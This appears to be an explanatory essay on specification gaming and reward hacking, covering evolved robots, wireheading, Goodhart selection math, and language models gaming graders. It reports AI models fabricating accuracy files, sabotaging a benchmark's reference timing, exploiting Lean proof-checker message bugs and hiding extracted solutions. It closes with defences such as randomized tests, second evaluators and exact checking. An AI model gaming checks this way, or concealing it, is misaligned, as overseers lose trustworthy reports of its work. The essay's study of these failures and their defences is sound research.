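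Repairs for the same behaviour can also differ in reliability. Closing the boundary works at every level of skill, but the penalty needed to keep agents from leaving the area depends on how often they win. Suppose a StarCraft II win is worth 1, the built-in AI wins 90% of its battles, and the learning agents win 20% of theirs. Leaving is then worth 0.9 minus the penalty and staying is worth 0.2, so the penalty has to exceed 0.7. Early in training, when the agents win nothing, it has to exceed 0.9. A penalty of 0.8 would therefore fail at first and work later.

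Re-implementation is the best of these criteria because it measures what defines substrate exploitation. Looking for the faulty layer gives a quick guess at the same answer. Where the repair was made is better treated as a record of what the engineers did.

### When the intended model is missing

Re-implementing a grader requires a description of what it should check, and some graders have none apart from their own code. If a benchmark's designers define a solution as correct whenever the test program accepts it, the grader is the specification. I(x) then equals A(x) for every candidate, the substrate term is always zero, and even deleting the answer files counts as specification gaming. Few designers would accept this, because they have some idea of what the program is supposed to check. A task description or a comment in the code can be enough to recover that idea.

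For some purposes, though, a high score is the goal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms want to know whether an algorithm can achieve the objective it is given. By that standard, finding a loophole is a success, and the Q*bert network that drove its score close to a million would have succeeded even though it played the game poorly.

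Human graders raise the same difficulty. In one experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged which of two clips came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. If the judges' approval was the objective, this was specification gaming. If the judges were instruments for detecting a grasp, they gave false readings, and the hand exploited the substrate. Dharna and colleagues classify it as specification gaming. The researchers' repair was to add visual cues to help people judge depth. This changed neither the objective nor the judges, so it doesn't settle the classification. Treating the judges as instruments seems more natural, since the researchers wanted a robot that could grasp objects.

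A second difficulty arises when designers never formed a view about a behaviour, because its classification then depends largely on the observer. Two very similar gaits show this. In one project, researchers collected walking styles for a six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought it was impossible for the robot to walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but it turned over and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this among unexpectedly good solutions. In a later project, a simulated humanoid fell down and pushed itself along with its hips, so that its feet hardly touched the ground. Dharna and colleagues list this as an exploited weakness in the environment, and they mention the elbow-walking robot as a similar exploit.

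Both teams were looking for unusual gaits. Lehman and colleagues report no error in the physics of the six-legged robot. Dharna and colleagues say that the humanoid exploited bugs in its physics engine, but they name none, and they attribute the gait to removing a rule that ended a run when the robot fell. If no bug helped the humanoid, the substrate term is close to zero in both cases, and the specification term depends on whether anyone objects to the gait. Whoever assigns the label then supplies a preference that the designers had not stated.

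### Weird machines

Computer security has a more exact account of what it means for a program to depart from its intended model. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien starts from the machine that a programmer has in mind, which has a set of permitted states and rules for moving between them. The actual program imitates this machine on a general-purpose processor, which can be in vastly more states. Some of those correspond to a permitted state, and others occur briefly in the middle of a permitted step. Dullien calls the rest weird states.

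A program that enters a weird state, one its design does not permit, usually keeps running. It still applies the rules written for permitted states, so each new input works like an instruction to an unplanned computer, called the weird machine. An exploit is a program for that computer that violates a security guarantee of the original design.

Dullien illustrates this with a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs and returns a secret to anyone who sends its password. The attacker can flip one bit of memory, except in a few protected cells. One version of the server keeps its entries in a linked list, where each entry includes the location of the next. After some ordinary requests, the attacker flips a bit in one of those locations. From then on the server runs only its normal code, but it reads the following entry one cell out of place and treats one of the attacker's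 own secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the server clears the misplaced entry, which overwrites someone else's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the other person's secret.

Another version keeps the same pairs in a plain array. Dullien proves that an attacker who flips a bit in this version gains no more than they could with about 10,000 extra ordinary requests. Both versions implement the same intended machine and are meant to provide the same guarantees, so no one could tell from the specification which one is safe.

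The simulated soft robots fit this description well. A robot whose lower cells are deep inside the ground is in a state that cannot occur in the intended physics. The contact code, written for slight overlaps, acts on that state anyway and throws the robot upwards. Dullien's attacker has to work out how the weird machine behaves, but evolution only has to keep the bodies that score well. Specification gaming doesn't require a weird state. For example, the sorting program that returned an empty list did nothing that its tests or its programming language ruled out.

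The theory has the same weakness as the re-implementation test. Dullien notes that a flaw cannot be defined without reference to a bug-free version, and that programmers often work from a very incomplete specification or none at all. If nobody decided what a state should mean, there is no way to tell whether it is weird.

### Agents inside their environment

All of this assumes a boundary between a candidate and the machinery that scores it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) questions that boundary by comparing two imagined agents. Alexei plays a video game and can affect it only through the controller. Most theories of rational choice describe agents like him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as everything else in it. No fixed set of channels limits how she and her surroundings affect each other.

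For Emmy, the computer that calculates her reward is another object she can act on. Demski and Garrabrant describe a learner whose programmers press a button when they approve of what it does. The learner gets more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want, a problem known as wireheading. They suggest a general pattern: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." Seizing a button is an ordinary physical act, and the word "substrate" refers to a part of the world that the designers have singled out. Everitt and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the tiles in their grid and describe reward tampering as one of the problems of embedded agency.

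Sims's swimmers look more like Alexei, since they could act only by moving their joints, while a program that can delete files looks more like Emmy. But limiting how an optimizer can act does not guarantee that it is separated from the machinery that scores it. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, so someone with only a controller can rewrite the program that keeps the score. In Dullien's terms, the moves are instructions for a weird machine. Alexei's isolation is part of an intended model and can fail like any other part.

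Both papers discuss a remedy in which the agent evaluates plans by applying its present reward function to the outcomes it expects, rather than by predicting the reward it will receive. A plan to seize the button then looks worthless, because the present function assigns no reward to seizing it. In the grid example, an agent of this kind that foresees changes to its reward function will avoid the user, to protect the mistaken function it started with, and will gather rocks. A version that plans as if the function will never change has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

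### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Krakovna and colleagues make the best case for treating both kinds of exploit as one category. They regard the sliding walker's simulator bug as incidental and say the real problem is "a failure of abstraction". Sims believed that creatures would need to walk to achieve a high average speed, and that his integrator was accurate enough for creatures that swim. Both beliefs simplified what would happen in his simulation, and the search found where each one failed.

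The distinction is unclear for other reasons too. The optimizer receives only A(x), which doesn't distinguish a bad formula from a faulty simulator. Every objective also has a physical form, as code on a computer or preferences in someone's head, and an agent that acts in the real world may be able to change it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a traffic system that could satisfy its users' wishes or nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach, and they see no clear line between the two. The bookkeeping equation also lets a designer turn the twitching swimmers into specification gaming by declaring that the intended model is whatever the simulator does.

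These arguments show that the boundary depends on a choice by the designers and can't be found by examining the optimizer alone. The choice still matters, because the two kinds of error need different tests. An engineer who knew only the laws of motion could have caught the swimmers by adding up their energy, which rose by more than their joints supplied. That engineer would have found nothing wrong with the towers, because seeing their fault required knowing that Sims wanted them to walk rather than fall over.

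Exploits of the machinery and exploits of the objective also need different fixes. Even a perfect simulator would not have stopped the towers from falling, and no rewording of the speed reward would have stopped the swimmers while the simulator's speed readings were wrong. Similarly, the remedy for wireheading doesn't fix a bad objective. It removes the agent's reason to seize the button, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone still has to specify the goal, and an agent that leaves a bad reward function alone will pursue it faithfully.

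Correcting the integrator protects every later experiment in that simulator, whatever its objective. Delaying the measurement helped only with creatures that might fall over, and the original formula would have produced falling towers in any other accurate simulator. Designers who want to use the distinction have to choose the intended model before the search begins, because a designer who decides afterwards can classify the same behavior either way. If Sims had written down that a creature's energy may rise only through work done by its joints, the swimmers would have counted as exploiting a bug.

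## Why stronger search finds more flaws

An optimizer can exploit a flaw only after trying a candidate that triggers it. A stronger search tries more candidates and chooses them better, so it is more likely to find one that triggers a flaw. The evidence is mixed on whether stronger AI models then use the flaws they find.

### How many tries a rare flaw needs

Suppose each candidate has a probability p of triggering a certain flaw. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of n candidates triggers it is

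1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each trial has an independent one-in-a-million chance of hitting a flaw, the chance of hitting it at least once is about 0.1% after a thousand trials, 22% after 250,000 and 63% after a million. Thompson's tone experiment tested at most 250,000 circuits, whereas one call to AlphaEvolve's language model can lead to millions of candidates. A designer who checks 50 candidates by hand has only about a 0.005% chance of hitting the flaw, so a clean result is almost no evidence of what the optimizer will find.

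Most candidates in a real search are small variations on earlier successes, not independent draws, so a search may spend its whole run far from a flaw, or start close to one and find it immediately. The formula also covers only the first hit, after which selection can spread the exploit through the population.

### Choosing the winner for its error

Some flaws only nudge a score up or down. Picking the highest score then favours candidates whose errors happen to be positive. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the largest of n errors is roughly

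σ√(2 ln n)

The formula gives 3.7σ for a thousand candidates and 5.3σ for a million, slightly above the true averages of about 3.2σ and 4.9σ. Going from a thousand candidates to a million makes the largest error only about 50% larger.

How much this matters depends on how much the candidates really differ. If their true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, and is independent of the error, then error accounts on average for a fraction

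σ² / (σ² + τ²)

of the winner's lead over a typical candidate. With σ equal to τ, half of the lead is error, however long the search runs. More search still finds better candidates in this case, but it overstates their quality by a growing amount.

The fraction itself rises if quality has a ceiling. A GPU kernel, for example, cannot run faster than the chip allows. Once many candidates are close to that limit, their real speeds hardly differ, and further search mostly selects for timing errors.

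#### When errors have heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If this probability is 1/x² for every x above 1, the largest error among n candidates is typically around √n, which is about 32 for a thousand candidates and 1,000 for a million.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study selection that keeps only candidates whose quality plus error exceeds a rising threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected candidates ends up no higher than the average of all candidates. They also prove that if the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected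 candidates rises without limit.

The 1/x² example illustrates the first result. An error above 100 turns up once in 10,000 candidates, while a normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of 1 essentially never reaches 100. Almost every candidate that scores above 100 therefore has ordinary quality and a huge error.

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually penalize it for drifting from the original model. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which is zero if training leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the rewards of the original model's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. In the 1/x² example, the original model produces a reward above a million once in a trillion outputs.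 A policy that raises this to once in 100,000, and otherwise behaves as before, increases the average reward by at least 10 with a divergence of only about 0.00015, even if its outputs are no better than the original model's.

The theorems don't establish whether real errors look like this. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for text that one of the models would overrate. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, even with a large divergence of about 13. But the reassuring theorem assumes that error and quality are independent, and Kwa and colleagues say this seems to be false in practice.

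Graders built from ordinary code may well have heavier tails than learned reward models, although the experiment did not cover such graders. The Q*bert bug raised scores from around 10,000 to around 960,000, and a candidate that controls the clock can report any speedup.

### Blind search and informed search

An evolutionary algorithm changes candidates at random and gets no information about them except their scores. It can find a flaw through one lucky change, or through a series of small changes that each raise the score.

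Thompson's early scoring rule for the tone experiment registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and it failed because it provided no such series. When he scored the average voltage instead, evolution succeeded, even though no circuit in the starting population showed any ability at the task.

A search can find a trick much faster if each step toward it raises the score. As a rough illustration, suppose a trick needs 40 particular bits, out of the 1,800 in Thompson's strings, to have the right values. If only the complete set raises the score, a random string has a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of containing it, or about one in 1.1 trillion. At five seconds a test, that many tests would take about 170,000 years. If every correct bit raises the score separately, a program could flip each of the 1,800 bits once, keep the improvements and finish in two and a half hours.

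Blind search also does better when there are many versions of a trick. Thompson's formula allowed either tone to produce the high output, and between generations 1,400 and 2,800 the best circuit switched from one to the other. He recommended this freedom because having more possible solutions makes it easier to find one. Likewise, a bug that a candidate can trigger in a thousand ways is much easier to find than one that needs an exact sequence.

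An agent that can read the grading code doesn't need partial successes to guide it, because it can work out the whole exploit before it tries anything. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and test a machine-learning model. It read the script that checked submissions and inferred that the script never loaded the trained model. It then submitted a file of plausible but made-up accuracy figures and an empty model file. The script required both files, so a blind search would have had to produce both at once to earn any credit.

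Zhong and colleagues, who told models to look for exploits in benchmarks, also compared agents that could read the grader's code with agents that could not. In one KernelBench task, the reported speedup was the reference program's running time divided by the candidate's. An agent that had read this formula left its own kernel unchanged and slowed the reference instead. It located the reference in the computer's memory and made it perform useless multiplications before every timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Agents with access to the code found this kind of exploit twice, while agents without access found none in 49 attempts. The true rate without access could be as high as about 6%, so the comparison supports an advantage for informed search but doesn't establish its size.

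An agent can still learn something about code that is hidden from it. During METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

### The agent that hallucinated its goal

A search can also reach new flaws by getting better at the task. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a game set in a dungeon full of monsters. One task was to find the oracle, a character several levels down. The agent earned a reward of 50 for reaching the oracle and nothing before that, so an agent with no prior knowledge had almost no chance of learning the task.

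The team therefore added a second reward. They showed the language model Llama 2 many pairs of messages from the game, asked it which message was more promising, and trained a reward function on its answers. An agent trained on both rewards succeeded in about 30% of games, though Dharna and colleagues give the rate as 40%. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

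The agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then killed the mold and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then approached a monster without attacking it. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the oracle. The grading code checked which character appeared to be next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

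An agent trained on the oracle reward alone did not find this exploit, and according to Dharna and colleagues, neither had earlier algorithms. They suspected that the second reward had made the search more powerful. That is plausible, because the exploit requires several skills in a row. If it had four steps and an unskilled player had a 1/30 chance of completing each, that player would succeed about once in 810,000 attempts. A player ten times as likely to complete each step would succeed about once in 81 attempts.

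Greater skill did not always lead to the exploit. When the team reworded the instructions to Llama 2 without changing their meaning much, the resulting agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real oracle. The original method also performed well on a version of the task that did not count hallucinated oracles, though its success rate was lower.

### Larger networks, more training and newer models

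Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether stronger agents exploit flawed rewards more. They trained agents on nine such rewards in four simulated settings and varied the size of the neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell while the flawed reward rose, and in four of those the change was sudden. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto the highway, but networks above a certain size stopped the car before it could merge, which kept the average speed high and left the car's passengers stuck.

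These were mostly badly written objectives, so the study provides little evidence about flaws in machinery. It does include one simulator bug, in the Atari game Riverraid. The reward favoured surviving without shooting, and some agents found a way to halt the plane at the start of a level while the game ran on. The larger networks generally just flew better, so the bug is not evidence that larger networks find more flaws.

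*Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides the closest comparison of language models trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. The two completed about the same share of tasks (78% and 81%), so a difference in general ability seems unlikely to explain a gap that large. OpenAI's models show the same pattern, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which was trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

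Neither comparison isolates reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in other parts of their later training. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions against inferring a general effect of model size from such rates, since training, prompts, architecture and tasks also vary.

Comparisons between generations suggest that newer models find flaws that older ones miss. Luo and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 on the SWE-bench Pro tasks that both passed. They found 25 tasks on which only Fable 5 committed a violation and one on which only Opus 4.7 did. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found 70 tasks on which only the newer model committed a violation and one on which only the older model did. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 committed a violation on one of 78 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on ten, and GPT-6 Astra on none of 68. Violations therefore did not rise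 with every generation, although the models did not all have the same access to leaked answers.

#### More attempts by the same model

Giving one model more attempts increases the amount of search without changing the model. *SpecBench* tracked the gap between visible and hidden test scores as agents kept revising their programs. The typical gap never closed and the worst gaps often widened, so extra search did not reliably repair programs that had been fitted to the visible tests. The result also depended on how the agent chose which version to revise. With one method, which always kept the best version so far, the typical gap stayed fairly flat.

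### When capable models exploit less

A more capable agent can also do the job properly, which removes much of the reason to cheat. In OpenAI's Minecraft experiments, some agents collected rewards for tools they had not really made. Dharna and colleagues report that a version trained first on the opening minutes of human games did not do this. The researchers explained that it already knew how to make tools. An agent that could use real tools earned more by making them, because only a real tool let it mine the materials that brought further rewards.

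*SpecBench* also found smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores in stronger models. All the models did almost equally well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden tests. *SpecBench* calls this gap reward hacking, but honest mistakes also contribute to it. A weak model that gets each feature working separately but cannot make them work together has a large gap without exploiting anything. The trend is therefore better evidence that stronger models write sounder programs than that they avoid exploits.

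Gabor and colleagues measured exploits more directly and found no significant trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones exploited flaws less. But OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 exploited flaws more on problems with ambiguous instructions, of which there were only nine. Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that exploits now occur on harder tasks than those they tested.

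*Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports that possibility. It includes harder versions of its tasks, which require more honest work but offer the same exploits. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on these versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be convincing on their own, but an increase in all 13 models is hard to attribute to chance.

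Harder tasks do not always have this effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small open models by reinforcement learning and then tested them on two sets of programming problems. The models cheated less on the harder set, where the highest cheating rate was 14% of the answers that passed the visible tests. According to the paper, this was because the exploits were harder to carry out there.

### What instructions can change

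Unlike an evolutionary algorithm, a language model can understand that an exploit is unwanted. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested whether telling models so reduces cheating. They altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a program could pass only by cheating, and told the models to follow the instructions. On tasks adapted from SWE-bench, the more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

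The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and not to force its code to pass. Another experiment let the model end the run by asking for human help.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | Short programming problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
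| Option to ask for help | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for help | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The prompt that almost eliminated cheating on short problems barely worked on large projects. The option to ask for help worked much better there for OpenAI's models, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The results show that one instruction can have very different effects on different tasks. But these tasks had no honest solution, so the percentages don't predict how often the models would cheat on ordinary work.

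Requests can also fail completely. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, describes a test in which the model reward hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request clearly did not solve the problem.

A model may even hide an exploit because it knows the exploit is unwanted. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden solutions in METR's tests and then tried to hide that it had done so.

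### Ability and tendency

The conflicting trends make more sense if the exploit rate has two parts. Let a be the chance that a model finds a working exploit during a task, and u the chance that it uses an exploit it has found. The exploit rate is then

r = a × u

Suppose an older model finds an exploit 5% of the time and uses it in 50% of those cases, while a newer model finds one 80% of the time and uses it in 2% of those cases. The rate of exploitation falls from 2.5% to 1.6%, although the newer model is sixteen times as likely to find an exploit. The rate can therefore fall while the ability to find exploits grows rapidly. Separating finding from using is a simplification, because a model with no tendency to cheat may never look for exploits, which also makes it less likely to find one.

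Researchers can get closer to measuring ability by telling a model to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 to cheat on an unprotected KernelBench task, 61% of its attacks succeeded. In AISI's hacking exercises, the same model cheated in 9.1% of runs. The tasks were too different to calculate u from these numbers, but a model can clearly do more than its ordinary behaviour shows.

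A model's tendency to cheat may also change during use. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten consecutive games of the word puzzle Wordle, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to see the answer. Once a model had cheated in one game, it almost always cheated again. Success with the exploit may have encouraged the model to reuse it, though some runs may have been more prone to cheating from the start.

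An evolutionary algorithm keeps whatever scores well, so u is effectively 1. A language model's restraint can disappear in the same way if an outer search runs the model many times and keeps the highest-scoring result. If a model exploits a task in 1.2% of independent runs, the chance of at least one exploit in 100 runs is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the exploit also outscores every honest solution, the search will select it. A model that consistently refused the exploit would not have this problem, but a low average exploit rate does not show that a model refuses consistently.

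## Making a score harder to fake

If a search keeps whatever scores highest, its designers have to stop exploits from outscoring legitimate solutions. They can vary the test conditions, score candidates a second time, check results exactly, watch for impossible quantities, or try to exploit the grader themselves before running the search.

### Randomizing what a solution should not rely on

In the 1990s, roboticists wanted to evolve controllers in simulation because testing each one on a real robot took too long. Every simulation leaves things out and gets the rest slightly wrong, so Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, looked for conditions under which the controllers would still work on the real robot.

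Jakobi divided what he called a minimal simulation into two parts. The *base set* contains the interactions that the robot needs for its task, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals, and the designer models these on purpose. The *implementation aspects* are details that the program needs to run but that have no basis in reality. The designer varies the implementation aspects so much from trial to trial that no controller can score reliably by using them. Smaller variations in the base set force controllers to tolerate modelling errors.

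Varying the test conditions can make a score harder to fake. Suppose a simulated robot has to turn at the end of a corridor that is always 50 cm long, and a correct turn earns 100 points. One controller ignores its sensors, turns after 50 cm and averages 100. Another senses the wall, turns correctly 90% of the time and averages 90, so selection favours the first. If the corridor's length instead varies evenly between 40 and 60 cm, and the blind turn works only between 48 and 52 cm, the first controller succeeds in 20% of trials and averages 20. The second still averages 90, so selection now favours it.

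More generally, if an exploit scores G in a fraction p of the settings and nothing in the rest, it loses to an honest solution with an average score of H only if

p × G < H

Randomization is weak against exploits with enormous payoffs. The Q*bert bug worked in only 8 of 30 randomized games, but those eight raised the average score to a record. Using the median instead would have removed the advantage.

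Running more trials also makes a score harder to fake. In a single trial, the blind controller has a 20% chance of looking perfect. Over ten trials, the number Jakobi used in his maze experiment, the chance falls to about one in ten million.

Adding noise within each trial is not enough. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulation. When the simulation was noisier than reality, some controllers came to depend on the extra noise because it was present in every trial, and they failed on the real robot. Jakobi's remedy was to change the noise level between trials.

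#### Results on real robots

In the maze experiment, the robot passed a light on one side of a corridor and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation contained no junction. When the robot reached the end of one corridor, the program moved it to the middle of another and rotated it by 90 degrees. This left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze has an opening, so the simulated sensors returned high, low or random readings for that stretch of wall, depending on the trial.

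A typical evolved network then succeeded in all 60 trials on the real robot. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulation. In a second experiment, a robot with a camera had to approach a triangle and avoid a square under flashing disco lights, and it succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Jakobi tested one network in each experiment, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it does.

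Jakobi later applied the method to an eight-legged robot in *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998). He did not model legs colliding or the belly dragging along the ground, because neither happens when a robot walks properly. He also used some false physics, in which a leg in the air still helped to move the robot, though less the higher it was. To go fast, a controller therefore had to lift any leg that was moving the wrong way, as a real walker does. An error in a simulator can thus be harmless if the behaviour that scores best in the simulator also works in reality.

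Roboticists now use a similar method called domain randomization. They train a policy in many versions of a simulator, with friction, masses, lighting or camera position drawn at random. As in Jakobi's work, someone has to decide what to vary.

#### Patterns that the designers left in

Designers can easily miss a pattern that lets agents score well without learning the task. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which simulated agents had to learn which foods were poisonous. The researchers randomly changed which foods were edible in each generation, so that evolution could not build in the answers. But they always alternated food and poison. The best networks used little of their sensory input and predicted the opposite of their last result. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

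Randomizing the test inputs did not stop Ofria's digital organisms, which performed the forbidden task only some of the time. If an organism performs the task with probability q, its chance of getting through k independent tests is

(1 − q)ᵏ

An organism passes only if it doesn't perform the task in any test. With ten tests, an organism that performs the task half the time passes only 0.1% of the time, but one that performs it 5% of the time passes about 60% of the time. More tests reduce the advantage such organisms can gain but don't eliminate it, so Ofria had to measure replication in the main environment instead.

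### Scoring the same candidate a second time

Varying the inputs to a simulator or grader does not change its code, so a bug that affects every trial remains. A second evaluator without the bug can expose it. The table applies this to some of the earlier cases.

| Case | Second evaluation likely to expose it | Second evaluation likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's twitching swimmers | A simulator with a more accurate method of integration | A different simulator that uses Euler's method with the same time step |
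| Feldt's overflow | The same simulation with a wider number format | The same program on another computer |
| The evolved radios | The same board in a shielded room | The same board near similar computers |
| The deleted answer files | The same tests with protected files | More tests whose answers the program can also delete |
| The sorting program that returned an empty list | Hidden tests that compare the items | Hidden tests that check only the order |
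| Sims's falling towers | None, since the flaw is in the objective | Any accurate simulator |

Two evaluators that each miss 5% of exploits will together miss only 0.25% if their errors are independent. If both use the same faulty library, they may still miss 5%. Boeing (2009), a doctoral thesis on physics simulation for robots, discusses combining several independent simulators. Simulators with different names are not necessarily independent, because they often share methods or code.

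The second evaluator also becomes less useful each time designers use it to decide whether to search again. Suppose each exploit has a 5% chance of passing it, and the designers repair and rerun the search until something passes. The chance that at least one of 20 different exploits passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Designers are safer if they keep one evaluator for a final check and replace its tests after a failure.

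### Exact arithmetic

Some results need no second check because a program can verify them without approximation. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that contains it. After every operation, the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the range always includes the true value, though it may be wider than necessary.

Interval checking covers the points between test points, which some of AlphaEvolve's checkers left unchecked. For the earlier example, cos(200πx), an interval checker evaluates the whole range from 0 to 0.01 at once. The cosine completes a full cycle there, so the checker returns the range from −1 to 1 and does not certify that the function is positive.

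A checker that uses interval arithmetic can also reject valid results. The function x² − x + 0.3 is never below 0.05. But when x is between 0 and 1, x² and x both lie between 0 and 1, and a simple interval checker treats them as unrelated, so it puts the function between −0.7 and 1.3. Splitting the range into ten equal pieces still doesn't prove that the function is positive, but splitting it into 25 does. Harder problems can need far more, especially if they have many variables.

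Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing each number as a fraction of two whole numbers. In ordinary 64-bit floating point, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, while 1/10 + 2/10 is exactly 3/10. For AlphaEvolve's overlap problem, a function made of flat steps whose heights are fractions would let a checker compute the peak exactly. But fractions can become unmanageably long. After 20 successive squarings, 3/10 has a denominator of more than a million digits. Numbers such as √2 and π cannot be written as fractions of whole numbers, so they need another method.

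### When an AI prover gets past the proof checker

Formal proof is the strictest kind of checking. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Users seldom write every step themselves, so they use commands called tactics, which are larger and less trusted programs that construct steps for the kernel to check. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean normally warns that the theorem is incomplete.

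*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, April 2025) presented AI models that write Lean proofs. In reinforcement learning, a proof earned a reward of 1 if the checking system accepted it and 0 otherwise. The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set based on a university mathematics competition. A much smaller model solved 13 problems that the larger one had not. It often used Cardinal.toNat, a function that converts the size of a set into a whole number. The paper presented this under the heading "skill discovery".

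In the Lean Zulip thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), Lean users found that both of the paper's sample proofs were incomplete. Each relied on the tactic "apply?", which searches Lean's library for a result that would finish the current step and inserts a "sorry" if the search fails. In Lean 4.12 and earlier, a failed search could also suppress errors and warnings if the proof contained a certain kind of expression whose type Lean had not fully determined. Cardinal.toNat could supply such an expression. Thomas Zhu, one of the users, wrote a two-step "proof" of a false statement, and Lean reported no error.

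DeepSeek used Lean 4.9. Huajian Xin, a co-author of the paper, said that the previous model's checking system had relied on Lean's messages and that the new model's probably did too. He had not seen "apply?" in the previous model's proofs. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the small model the trick, since any proof that used it successfully would have earned full reward. Zhu strongly suspected that all the small model's proofs with Cardinal.toNat had the same flaw, but participants in the thread examined only the published examples.

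The damage to the paper's other results seems limited. One of the 439 solutions DeepSeek released for another benchmark, MiniF2F, had the flaw, and that solution did not count towards the reported test score. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a later paper on a competing prover, credits DeepSeek's larger model with 47 PutnamBench problems instead of 49.

#### What the kernel protected

The kernel never accepted the false proofs. Lean had not stored the theorems, so no later proof could use them. The flaw was in the messages that DeepSeek's system apparently relied on instead of the kernel's check.

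While investigating, Zhu found a second bug, in Lean 4.19. A command that lists a theorem's unproved assumptions could report none for a theorem that contained a "sorry", although Lean did display an error message. When another user tried to use such a theorem to prove that 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel rejected the attempt because it had no record of the theorem. A system would have needed to read the list of assumptions to catch the first bug and the error messages to catch the second.

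Rerunning the kernel is not enough by itself either. The tool lean4checker passes stored proofs through the kernel again, but Zhu found that it gave no error for the DeepSeek proofs, probably because Lean had stored no theorem for it to reject. A program for grading students' work caught the flaw because it looked for the required theorem and found it missing. In another Lean Zulip thread (2025), Jason Rute recommended that PutnamBench check the list of assumptions and ideally run lean4checker as well.

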